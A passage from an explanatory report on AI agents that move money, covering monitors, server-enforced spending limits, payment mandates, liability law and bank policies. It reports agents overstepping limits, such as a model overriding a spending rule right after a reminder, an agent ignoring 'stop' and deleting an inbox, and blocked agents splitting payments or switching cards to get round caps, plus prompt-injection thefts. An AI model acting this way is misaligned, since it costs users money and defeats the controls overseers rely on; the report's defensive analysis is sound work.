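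Separate dates prevent confusion about when a problem began. For example, Global News dates the earliest of OpenAI's published cases to October 2025, while Forlini dates it to January 2026. The platform should also record payments that a limit blocked, because they reveal the same faults without any loss of money.

Incident records need separate entries for a monitor's alert and a reviewer's verdict. OpenAI offers developers a monitor that checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that an alert means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

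Recording how each case was found also helps a platform estimate how many it has missed. Suppose that over a year the monitor finds 40 wrong payments and customers report 30, with 12 cases in both groups. The monitor caught 12 of the 30 that customers reported, or 40%. If it catches 40% of all wrong payments, there were about 100. The platform knows of 58, so about 42 remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch a wrong payment whether or not a customer reports it. Large errors are probably easier for both the monitor and customers to detect, in which case the true total is higher than 100.

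## Which limits can a platform enforce whatever the agent decides?

A platform can limit how much money a mistake loses without knowing how often its agent makes one. To do this, the platform's own servers apply restrictions, called enforced limits, to every action the agent requests.

Suppose the standing instructions tell an agent never to send more than $500. The model reads this as text, along with everything else in its context. It may misread the rule, lose it when the scaffold summarises a long session, or override it. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes overrode its limits straight after a reminder of them. To enforce the rule, the platform checks the amount in ordinary software after the model has made its request. The server sends a payment of amount a only if

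a ≤ c and S + a ≤ B,

where c is the cap on a single payment, S is the amount already spent in the period, and B is the budget for that period. The agent's reasons don't enter into it.

A spending limit enforced by a server can still fail if engineers build it incorrectly. Suppose an agent has spent $4,600 of a $5,000 budget and two requests for $400 arrive together. If the server checks both before recording either, it will approve both, and the total will reach $5,400. To prevent this, the server has to count the money as spent as soon as it approves a request, before it checks the next one. It also has to use its own records to determine what each payment is for. If refunds have a higher cap and the agent decides which payments are refunds, it can use the higher cap for any payment.

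The limit covers only the routes that pass through the server. An agent that signs in to a bank with the user's password may be able to open the settings page and raise the cap.

### Robinhood's separate accounts

The broker Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents, such as Claude and ChatGPT, on 27 May 2026. Robinhood (2026) said at launch that a customer opens a separate trading account for the agent, which can use only the money deposited there. If a customer has $40,000 in a main portfolio and $1,000 in the agent's account, the agent can lose only the $1,000. A separate account is probably the most useful single limit because it caps losses from every kind of failure, including manipulation and behaviour that nobody foresaw, although it doesn't protect the money in the agent's account.

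The separation restricts only trading. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can still read the account numbers, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. A prompt injection could therefore cause an agent with $1,000 to spend to reveal the details of a much larger portfolio.

Borrowing can also make a customer lose more than the deposit. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covered employees testing an agent before its release, warned that they could lose more than they put in if they opened the agent's account as a margin account, which allows borrowing from the broker. Customers' terms may differ, but any platform that wants to cap a customer's losses at the deposit has to rule out borrowing and automatic top-ups.

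Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* explains that customers who let an agent use a Robinhood credit card must either approve each purchase in the company's banking app or set a monthly limit. Unlike with ChatGPT Wallet, the agent receives a working card number, which it could type into a fraudulent site. The monthly limit should still hold, because it applies to the card itself. The card is virtual, so the customer can delete it without replacing their main card. Customers can also ask for an alert when a purchase exceeds an amount they choose, Fortune (2026) reported.

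Robinhood has changed the trading product several times since May.

| | At launch, May 2026 | By autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents | Outside agents only | Outside agents, and agents built into the app |
| Money at risk | The deposit in the agent's account | The same |
| What agents can trade | Shares | Shares, options and cryptocurrency |
| Approval of trades | The agent showed a preview, but users could tell it not to ask | On by default in the app, though users can turn it off; still rolling out for outside agents |
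| Limit on trade size | None in the launch announcement | Users can set one |

*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports the limit on trade size, and a guide by the comparison site Finder describes the wider range of assets. Finder also says that agents cannot transfer cryptocurrency out of the account. That restriction would do more than any cap to prevent a repeat of the Lobstar Wilde case, because the agent could not give its holding to a stranger, though it could still buy a worthless coin.

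At launch, Robinhood warned customers that agents "may behave in unexpected ways" and that their strategies may be hard to stop in real time. It also said it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents. Its October product page, *Put institutional power to work*, uses the same wording. This warning suits an outside agent better than one in the app. According to the employee agreement, Robinhood itself runs the tools and interface around the in-app model, so it can supervise much of what that agent does.

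### Caps and approved recipients

A cap on each payment stops a single large mistake, such as an extra zero. A daily or monthly cap stops an agent from repeating a smaller one indefinitely. How well a cap works depends on which charges it counts and over what period. Fees and a tip more than doubled the price of the eggs Operator bought, so a $25 cap would have stopped that purchase only if it applied to the full charge. If a $1,000 monthly cap resets on the first, an agent can spend $1,000 on 31 January and another $1,000 the next day. A platform can prevent this by counting spending over the previous 30 days at every payment.

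A list of approved recipients limits where money can go. It would stop most thefts by prompt injection, because the attacker's account is not on the list. It would not stop an agent from paying the electricity company $720 instead of $60, or from paying it twice. The list has to store account numbers as well as names. Otherwise, an agent that reads a forged email about a supplier's "new bank details" will send the money to the forger under the supplier's name. The agent also must not be able to add recipients.

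Combining the two kinds of limit can still leave total spending uncapped. If a firm allows its agent to pay each supplier up to $1,000 a month, the agent can spend $5,000 with five suppliers, and adding a sixth raises the total to $6,000 without anyone approving the increase. The payments company Dakota deals with this in its own system by refusing to add a recipient unless the rule also has an overall ceiling. It treats replacing a recipient as an addition, because the new one starts with an unused budget.

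### An intended $300 becomes $450,000

Suppose a wallet holds $449,700 worth of a coin. An agent buys another $300 worth to give to someone, mistakes the new balance of $450,000 for the amount it just bought, and sends it all. This is roughly what Lobstar Wilde's operator believes happened.

| Limit | What the server does | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $500 cap on each payment | Refuses the transfer | None, unless the agent splits it up |
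| Balance check before and after the purchase | Finds that the holding grew by only $300 and refuses to send more | None |
| Balance check after the transfer | Finds $450,000 missing and alerts the user | $450,000, unless someone can reverse it |
| One-hour delay | Holds the transfer and alerts the user | None if the user cancels in time, otherwise $450,000 |

The cap is the simplest of these limits, but an agent determined to complete the transfer could split the $450,000 into 900 payments of $500, so the platform needs a daily limit too. The cap also depends on the server converting coins to dollars correctly. If the server puts the decimal point three places too far to the left, it will value the transfer at $450 and allow it.

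The balance check avoids that problem if it counts coins and ignores their price, but it requires the server to have a record that the gift was supposed to come from the latest purchase. Without that record, the server could apply a cruder rule and refuse any transfer of more than, say, a tenth of a holding. This rule would also block a user who really wanted to empty the wallet, so the platform would have to let the user override it.

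A delay gives people time to notice problems that no rule covers, but only if they know a transfer is waiting. Lobstar Wilde's operator, Nik Pash, heard about the transfer from other people. Nobody outside the platform would have seen it during a delay, so he would have depended entirely on the platform's alert. If he had been asleep, the money would still have gone, just an hour later. The platform could instead cancel large transfers that nobody confirms, which would turn the delay into a requirement for approval.

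Delaying payments to new recipients helps against thieves, who usually need the agent to pay an account it has never paid before. A thief could first ask the agent for $1, wait until the account counts as familiar, and then ask for more, so the platform should also delay unusually large payments to familiar recipients.

### Previews and human approval

A preview shows what an action would do before it happens. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and a separate tool that places the order. With a similar simulation tool, Andrew's agent could have checked the gym's system without cancelling anyone's place. Someone who reads the preview can also catch mistakes in the order, such as 1,000 shares instead of 10.

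At launch, Robinhood largely left it to the agent to preview trades and get the customer's confirmation. It warned that an agent told to act without asking could place trades without that confirmation. An agent can skip this kind of preview, just as it can ignore an instruction in its prompt. To enforce a preview, the server has to refuse any order the user has not approved and check that the order it receives is identical to the one the user saw. The figures the user sees should also come from the server's records. If the agent writes the summary and has misread the bill, it can ask the user to approve "your usual electricity payment" when it is about to send $720.

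Approval can catch mistakes that fixed rules miss, since a person may remember cancelling a subscription or notice that a supplier's name looks wrong. But Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of its permission requests. They weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been fine. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. Many of them had apparently stopped checking each step and were watching for trouble instead. This works reasonably well for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but badly for payments, because the money may be gone before anyone steps in.

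Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for payments, but the volume of activity suggests that approving everything would be unworkable. In September, Robinhood (2026) counted almost 30 million uses of its tools a day, or about 200 for each agent account. Trades are probably a small part of that total because the tools also look up prices and balances, although Roberts describes all these uses as transactions.

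A platform can catch more errors by asking the user to approve fewer payments. Suppose an agent makes ten payments a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, or 3.65 a year. If the user has to approve every payment but reads only one request in five, they will catch about 0.7 errors a year. Now suppose the platform asks only about large payments and those to new recipients, which make up 5% of payments but half of the errors. The user gets a request every other day. If they read four in five, they will catch about 1.5 errors a year, and probably the more expensive ones. These numbers are invented, and a platform would need to measure its own. To estimate how often users read requests, it could occasionally show them a clearly wrong payment that it won't send, and count how many approve it.

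Broad permissions have a similar weakness, as Matt Robb found after choosing "Allow Always" for Muse's messages to buyers. A platform can label such a button with the most expensive action it would allow.

### Revocation and the stop button

A platform can revoke an agent's access by cancelling the key or card the agent uses, so that its next request fails. This works even if the model does not follow a "stop" typed into the chat, as happened when an agent deleted a Meta executive's inbox. Robinhood's customers can disconnect an agent or delete its virtual card with one tap.

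A stop button helps with mistakes that continue. If a faulty agent sends $400 every minute and the user notices after half an hour, it has spent $12,000. With a daily cap of $2,000, the server would have refused the sixth payment, and the user would have had the rest of the day to stop the agent. Neither the cap nor the button would recover the five payments already sent.

Under Robinhood's employee agreement, pausing an agent with the button blocked new instructions but did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received. The agreement also allowed scheduled tasks to run as often as once a minute and place several trades each time. A better emergency control would block new requests, cancel everything still pending, and list what has already gone through. Users need the list because stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause losses. For example, if an agent sells shares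 to pay a tax bill and the user stops it before it pays, the user needs to know that the bill is still due.

### Mandates and the Agent Payments Protocol

The limits described so far work on a single platform. When an agent shops across the web, the merchant and the bank can't see what the user told it. A mandate gives them a verifiable record of what the user has authorised. Google announced the best-known standard for mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and added support for purchases made while the user is away.

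AP2 uses one mandate for the purchase, sent to the merchant, and another for the payment, sent to the companies that handle the money. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, and a closed mandate covers one specific order.

If the user is present when the agent shops for the bag of coffee under $25, the agent fills a basket and the shop returns a signed description of the order with its price. The user sees this description on a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a trusted surface. The user then signs both closed mandates. Each mandate is tied to the order by a hash, a short code calculated from the order's text. If anyone changes the price from $18 to $180, the hash no longer matches.

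If the user will be away, they sign the open mandates in advance. These might allow one bag of this coffee, from either of two shops, for up to $25, before midnight. They also contain the agent's public key, which others can use to check the agent's signature. When the agent finds the coffee, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the user's open ones.

- The merchant checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets the user's conditions for the purchase.
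- The credential provider, such as a wallet or a bank, checks the payment against the user's conditions before it releases a means of paying. The card network may check them too.
- The merchant's payment processor checks that this means of paying is valid for this particular order.

All of these checks must run in ordinary software, even at a company that uses agents for other things. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include permitted recipients, a range for the amount, and a total budget for repeated payments, so a mandate can pass most of the caps described above to companies that have never dealt with the user.

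The signatures prove what the user approved, which may differ from what they wanted. The agent drafts the mandates, so if it writes $250 instead of $25, the user has to notice before signing. A mandate that only caps the price at $25 would allow a $24 coffee order that includes an unwanted gift box. AP2 lets companies rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential, which makes the record weaker evidence of what the user saw.

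An agent could also use one open mandate several times. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting it again unless the earlier attempt was rejected, but this rule only works if the agent follows it. Two shops that don't share records could each receive a valid-looking mandate for one bag of coffee. The credential provider is best placed to prevent this because it sees the payment requests and can refuse the second.

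Mandates cover only deals that pass through the protocol. Sebastian Heyneman's agent could have agreed to the Davos sponsorship without presenting a mandate. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes agentic payments as those where agents decide whether, when and how to pay within rules set beforehand. An agent can make a promise outside those rules long before any payment is due.

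### Losses that stay under every cap

Suppose a platform caps each customer's spending at $500 per payment and $5,000 per month, and allows payments only to approved recipients. An agent that pays a $20 subscription every day instead of every month will spend about $600 a month, and the server will approve every payment. A single customer might notice the error. But if a software update causes the same agent to overpay by $30 for each of 100,000 customers, the overpayments will total $3 million, and the caps on individual customers won't stop them.

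Small trading losses can also add up. Suppose an agent with $5,000 buys and sells the same shares 20 times a day and loses 0.1% each time because the buying price is slightly higher than the selling price. After 20 trading days and 400 round trips, it has about 67% of its money left (0.999⁴⁰⁰), a loss of roughly $1,650. Every order was small, and the agent never left its account, so a limit on order size would not have stopped it. A limit on losses would. For example, the server could suspend trading once the account is down 5% in a week, though this would also suspend a sensible investor during a bad week for the market.

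The platform can compare the payments an agent makes with the payments it should be making. One electricity bill a month should produce one payment a month, so the server can hold a second payment with the same recipient and amount. It can also check across all customers for a sudden rise in payments to one company. These checks depend on guessing which patterns will matter, so they are weaker than a cap. They will catch duplicates far more reliably than they will catch an agent that has chosen a slightly worse insurance policy for everyone.

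### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Small orders have already caused a disaster in the stock market. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once activated an old function, and the eighth server still had that function. It filled a customer's large order by sending out smaller ones, but because of a change made years earlier, it no longer detected when the large order was complete.

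According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, 212 customer orders turned into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. The trades covered 397 million shares, an average of about 100 each, so a cap on the size of a single order would have done almost nothing. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to any software that could stop orders.

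Human oversight failed too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there as well.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires automatic checks before an order reaches an exchange. A broker must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an abnormal price or size, or appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, and it paid $12 million.

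The rule is a good precedent because its checks don't depend on understanding the program that places the orders, so they apply just as well to orders from a language model. Knight's loss also shows why a platform needs a limit on the total as well as on each action, and why software has to enforce it. But the SEC did not treat such limits as sufficient, and it also faulted how Knight tested and installed its software.

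Payments are harder to check than share orders. A broker can reject an offer of $50 for a share that trades at $20, but a server has no market price to compare with an electricity bill, and both $60 and $720 are plausible. Knight could also sell the shares it had bought by mistake, although at a heavy loss, while somebody who pays the wrong person has nothing to sell. The rule mainly protects brokers and markets from orders that customers can't pay for, so a customer can still lose an entire deposit on terrible trades without coming near a credit limit.

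### What the limits cost

Some agents are useful only because they are fast. Google's example of a purchase without the user present is buying tickets the moment they go on sale, and a one-hour delay would make that pointless. Robinhood plans a feature, Loops, that would let an agent look for trades overnight. Customers who keep trade approvals on would have to wake up for each one, so many will presumably turn them off. A separate account and a loss limit suit these uses better, because they let the agent act at once and restrict only its losses.

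Limits also block payments that users want to make. If 97 of a household's 100 monthly payments are under $500, a $500 cap will block three legitimate payments a month, perhaps including the rent. If the cap stops one serious mistake every few years, it will block over a hundred legitimate payments for each mistake, and the household may well remove it. The platform could ask the user to approve payments above $500 instead of refusing them, and let the user set a separate limit for the landlord.

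An agent that is blocked from sending $900 may look for another way to pay, such as making two payments of $450, using a different card, or emailing the supplier to ask for a split invoice. The server's refusal should tell the agent to stop and ask the user, but the agent may ignore that instruction. The platform should also suspend the agent's access after a few refused attempts and show the user what the agent was trying to do.

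## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment nobody intended?

Some wrong payments will get past every limit, and someone has to bear the loss. Under American law, who bears it depends mostly on whether the customer authorised the payment. This test is hard to apply to agents, because a user can authorise an agent to pay a $60 bill without authorising it to pay $720.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, separates two disputes. In the first, the user wants the money back from the bank. Goodwin considers this largely settled in the bank's favour. Users who share their login with a person or an AI agent normally bear any resulting losses, unless they had already told the bank that the access was over or the bank broke its own security procedures. In the second, the user wants compensation from the platform whose agent made the payment, and no statute settles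 that.

### Transfers from a bank account

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, including debit card payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, defines an unauthorised transfer in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* as one that someone other than the consumer started without actual authority and from which the consumer received no benefit. The bank must then investigate and correct the error, and the regulation limits the consumer's loss.

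The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, makes an exception when a consumer gives someone a card, PIN or similar means of access, along with authority to make transfers. If that person exceeds the authority, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A user who gave an agent a bank login to pay the $60 bill would therefore probably have no claim against the bank for the extra $660.

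The commentary gives a family member and a co-worker as examples and does not mention software. Goodwin still reads the rule as covering AI. But The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports that American officials think the law may need clarifying on how customers authorise autonomous systems, so the point may be less settled than Goodwin suggests.

By contrast, a transfer is unauthorised if a criminal hacks a company that holds a customer's login and uses it to make the transfer. The bank can't use the customer's carelessness as a reason to increase their liability. The CFPB gives the example of someone who writes a PIN on the card. The same rule would cover a transfer by a thief who copied a bank password from an agent's memory file.

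Prompt injection is harder to classify because the thief never holds the password. The thief plants text that leads an agent the user did authorise to make the transfer. The bank could argue that the agent exceeded its authority, and the user could argue that the transfer was obtained by fraud. The CFPB wrote most of its answers in 2021, before such agents existed, and they don't cover this case. Digital Transactions (2026) describes a similar hijacking and finds no established way to divide the loss between the customer, the agent's provider and the bank.

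A platform can also have its own duties under Regulation E. The CFPB counts a company as a financial institution if it holds a consumer's account, or if it issues a means of access and agrees to provide transfer services. A platform that keeps its users' money in a wallet could easily qualify, and it would then have to investigate errors just as a bank does. A platform whose agent only types into the bank's website probably wouldn't qualify.

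### Credit cards and business payments

For credit cards, Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but it defines unauthorised use more narrowly than the rules for bank transfers do. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* treats a use as unauthorised only if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists, roughly, when the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to think that the person has permission. The commentary repeats the exception for people who exceed their authority.

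An agent told only to compare prices, like the one that bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, does not fit the exception well. The user gave it access to a card but no authority to buy anything. State law determines whether that access gave the agent apparent authority, and a user who kept the eggs would struggle to show they received no benefit.

Credit card users can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects merchants to bear most of these losses in practice, and expects some users who simply regret a purchase to claim a delivery problem. A large merchant can pass the risk to the agent's platform by contract, but a small one usually lacks the bargaining power. Its payment processor may also drop it if it gets too many chargebacks.

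Businesses get less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs commercial payment orders and wire transfers. Goodwin explains that a bank and its customer can agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. So if a firm's agent sends $50,000 to the wrong supplier with the correct codes, the firm will probably bear the loss. Businesses can also have less protection on credit cards, because an organisation with ten or more employee cards may agree with the issuer to give up the $50 limit.

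### Disputes between the user and the platform

A user who can't recover the money from the bank may seek it from the platform. Courts would then apply general principles of agency law to what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive. Signed mandates would help show what the user approved.

The conditions a user sets would not settle every dispute over who bears a loss. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight matching all of them but leaving one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could say that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the platform could say that nobody mentioned it. Reviewing every term before each purchase would prevent the argument, but it might take the user as much work as booking the flight.

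### What the banks did in October 2026

On 22 October, Axios reported that American banks had detected AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. Some had contacted call centres or seemed to go beyond their instructions, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. In many cases the customers had shared their passwords. A banking source told Reuters that banks can't automatically call such activity unauthorised, since the account holder chose to share the login. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents but said it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms.

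Several banks had acted before the Axios story. The table draws on National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

| | Agents that log in as the customer | Read-only access to account data |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked | Through services such as Plaid |
| Citi | Not permitted | Through certain approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked | Controlled connections in development |
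| Wells Fargo | Permitted at the customer's own risk | Through open banking connections |

Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who should be liable for the payments they make. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

An agent that logs in with a customer's password is a security risk because the bank's systems can't distinguish it from the customer. It has the same permissions, and its actions aren't recorded separately. The bank can't tell whether the customer authorised the agent, whether the agent is exceeding its instructions, or whether a thief is running it.

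Banks also stand to lose money if agents move customers' idle cash from current accounts paying about 0.1% into products paying 3.3% or more. The Paypers reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. Blocking all transfers by agents protects those deposits as well as the customers. Moynihan's approach would be a better sign that safety is the main motive, since a customer could still approve a transfer to a savings account that pays more.

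The technology investor David Sacks argued that most of the reported activity was customers sharing logins and was in no way a cyberattack. In a statement quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he called read-only access a sensible interim step and urged banks to support agents that users direct. Federal rules could eventually push banks to do so. A 2024 rule would have made banks share account data with services the customer authorises, but a court blocked its enforcement. The CFPB is now rewriting the rule, and one open question is who counts as a customer's authorised representative (Hunton's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, 2026).

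### Do the banks' new terms change who pays?

In November, banks began telling customers that they could be liable for AI mistakes. Ally warned customers by email that AI services might misunderstand instructions or take unintended actions and cause significant losses. Citi posted a similar warning on its website and app, and Chase cautioned that authorised transactions might not be reversible, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). Since 24 November, Wells Fargo's terms have treated every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised, and JPMorgan's will do much the same from 1 January.

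These terms can't override federal law, because the statute behind Regulation E voids any agreement in which a consumer waives the rights it grants. That may not help customers much with ordinary mistakes, because the official commentary already makes them liable when somebody they authorised exceeds that authority. The terms therefore probably change little for a Wells Fargo customer whose agent overpays a bill.

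The new terms could conflict with the law in two other situations. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that banks hold customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent. But if the hacker steals the login and makes the transfer, Regulation E treats the transfer as unauthorised, regardless of the contract. A bank also can't hold a customer liable for transfers an agent makes after the customer has told the bank to cut off the agent's access. Hunton advises banks to make sure they can act on such a notice, for example by replacing the customer's credentials.

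TechRadar reports that Citi places no extra liability on customers who use its own AI tools. That is reasonable, since Citi controls those tools, but it also gives customers a reason to choose them over a competitor's agent.

### Card networks, guarantees and regulators

Visa has put more of the burden on the companies that provide agents. According to Goodwin, a provider must register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records. A provider that complies will probably avoid fines from Visa, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding the authority they gave it.

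American Express goes further and covers incorrect purchases by agents. Kiplinger describes it as the only credit card provider to do so, but its article doesn't give the conditions. Cover that includes mistakes such as buying the wrong size of shoe would protect customers more than cover limited to purchases that break a recorded instruction. The Straits Times reports that in Asia, the payments company Ant International offers businesses a 100% guarantee against losses from agents that misread an instruction or are taken over by hackers.

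On 22 September, six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published principles for shopping by AI agents. They complain that the allocation of liability is "unclear and inefficient" and that dispute procedures leave out some of the companies involved, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). A chargeback, for instance, involves the cardholder, the banks and the merchant, but not the company that built the agent, which may have the only record of why the agent bought something.

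The head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore warned consumers on 19 November against giving agents their logins, and also said that many financial institutions have yet to set terms or channels for agents. The authority is helping to create a test environment in which customers' agents can make payments within defined limits. The tests would give Singapore evidence about how agents behave before it has to decide who pays for their mistakes.

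### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling the question before each job begins. Safety techniques can make failure less likely, but a user who hands over money wants a promise of compensation if it happens anyway. The paper calls this the guarantee gap. Its Agentic Risk Standard is a set of rules for holding funds and paying claims. In the paper's example, a user wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars.

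1. The user and the agent's provider sign an agreement that defines the task, the fee and what counts as success.
2. The user's $2 fee goes into escrow, meaning that neither side can take it until the job has been checked.
3. An underwriter, which plays the part of an insurer, assesses the risk. It offers cover for a premium of 20 cents if the provider puts up $1 as collateral.
4. If both accept, the system releases the $10. The provider makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
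5. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the exchange succeeded, the provider gets the fee and its collateral back. If it failed in a way the policy covers, the user gets the fee back and the underwriter pays for the loss, up to a limit. The provider may lose its collateral.

If the user declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if the user explicitly accepts the full risk. Jobs that put none of the user's existing money at risk, such as writing a report, need only the escrow.

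The premium in the researchers' simulation is

premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + λ),

where p is the estimated chance of failure, M is the money at risk, D is the collateral, and λ is a margin for costs and profit. For a $1,000 job with a 5% chance of failure and $200 of collateral, the expected cost to the underwriter is $40. A 25% margin makes the premium $50.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. With no margin added to the premium, the insurance scheme cut users' losses by 61%. When a margin doubled the premium, the scheme cut losses by only 24%, because the share of users who bought cover fell from 45% to 13%. These figures leave out the premiums users paid, so they overstate how much users benefited. Hua and colleagues also did not try to match real failure rates.

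The underwriter became insolvent when it charged no margin, and the paper concludes that a margin is necessary. A real underwriter would need one to cover its costs and bad years. But under the paper's own formula, a premium without a margin breaks even on average, so the simulated loss must have been bad luck in that set of jobs. More worryingly, an underwriter that failed to recognise any risk charged nothing, signed up 82% of users, and ended far deeper in debt. Users looked very well protected in that part of the simulation, even though a bankrupt underwriter can't pay their claims.

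Hua and colleagues accept that pricing the risk is the main obstacle. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a payment agent's failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to about one in 1,000, so the fair premium on a $500 payment could be anywhere from nothing to 50 cents. The evaluator's job is also difficult, because a receipt can show that an exchange took place at a given rate but not whether the user would have wanted the connecting flight.

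Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the standard. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports that two of the seven work at t54, a startup that publishes the software, and that one of them, Chandler Fang, founded the company. A third works at Virtuals, whose system for trade between agents uses a similar escrow. The others are at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia and Stanford. The standard is open source, so anyone can check the rules, but independent data on claims would be better evidence that it works.

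### Who should bear the loss?

Suppose an agent's mistakes cost a platform's users $2 million a year, and a new check costing $600,000 would prevent three quarters of those losses. If the platform reimburses every loss, the check saves it $1.5 million, so it will pay for the check. If it reimburses only a fifth, the check saves it $300,000, and its only financial reason to buy the check is the risk of losing customers. That risk may be small if users blame themselves or never notice the errors.

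The case for leaving losses with users is that they choose the agent, set its budget and know what they want. Full reimbursement would encourage some of them to give vague instructions, or to claim they never wanted a purchase they regret. Careful users would pay for this through higher fees. But users can't inspect the model, and none of them can see that the agent has made mistakes with the same biller's invoices 14 times.

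Banks already handle disputes and can absorb losses that would ruin a household. Digital Transactions notes that public pressure has changed who pays before, in the fights over reimbursing people tricked into sending money through services such as Zelle. A bank that had to cover every agent's mistakes would have a strong incentive to improve its fraud checks, but an even stronger one to block outside agents completely, because it didn't choose them and doesn't know what the user asked for.

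Merchants should bear the loss when they mislead an agent, for example with hidden text that gets it to add a gift box to the order. An honest merchant that ships what the agent ordered has done nothing wrong and usually could not have known that the user wanted something else.

The platform is usually best placed to prevent unintended payments, because it chooses the model, sets the enforced limits, keeps the records and can spot the same fault across many customers. It therefore makes sense for the platform to reimburse any payment that departs from the user's recorded instruction. Users could bear the cost of choices their instructions left open, and perhaps the first $20 of any claim, so that they have a reason to be careful. However, the platform also decides how to record the instruction, and it could protect itself by asking users to approve a very broad one.

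A platform also needs enough money to honour its promise to reimburse. One faulty software update could produce millions of dollars in claims at once, which a startup might not have. Insurance could cover these claims, but insurers may not know how much of the risk they already carry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that most of it falls under existing cyber and liability policies that neither mention agents nor charge for covering them. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

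## Why keep researching agent safety after launch, and what should be studied?

A platform that refunds a wrong payment still has an agent that may make the same payment tomorrow. Finding out why takes research, and the case for continuing that research after launch rests on five premises:

1. Tests before launch cannot bound rare failures.
2. Models, tools and instructions keep changing, so test results go out of date.
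3. Live use creates conditions that no test contained.
4. Enforced limits stop only the harms that someone anticipated.
5. Studying failures prevents enough of them to justify the cost.

If all of these hold, a platform should keep studying agents for as long as it lets them move money. Doubts about testing could also lead someone to conclude that agents shouldn't move money at all, which is roughly what several American banks have decided.

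### How well the premises hold up

Tests can bound the rate of rare failures. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) bound a more useful quantity, the chance that the next task will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. They start from the Good-Turing estimator, which can estimate the chance that the next animal in a survey will belong to an unrecorded species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. If 10,000 test payments reveal 40 kinds of failure, and 12 of those kinds appeared only once, the chance that the next payment fails in a new way is about 12 in 10,000.

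A developer who recalculates this figure every day, and stops testing when it looks low enough, will tend to stop on a day when it is low by chance. Li and colleagues replace the figure with an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding agents, their limit was tighter than those they got from the older estimator.

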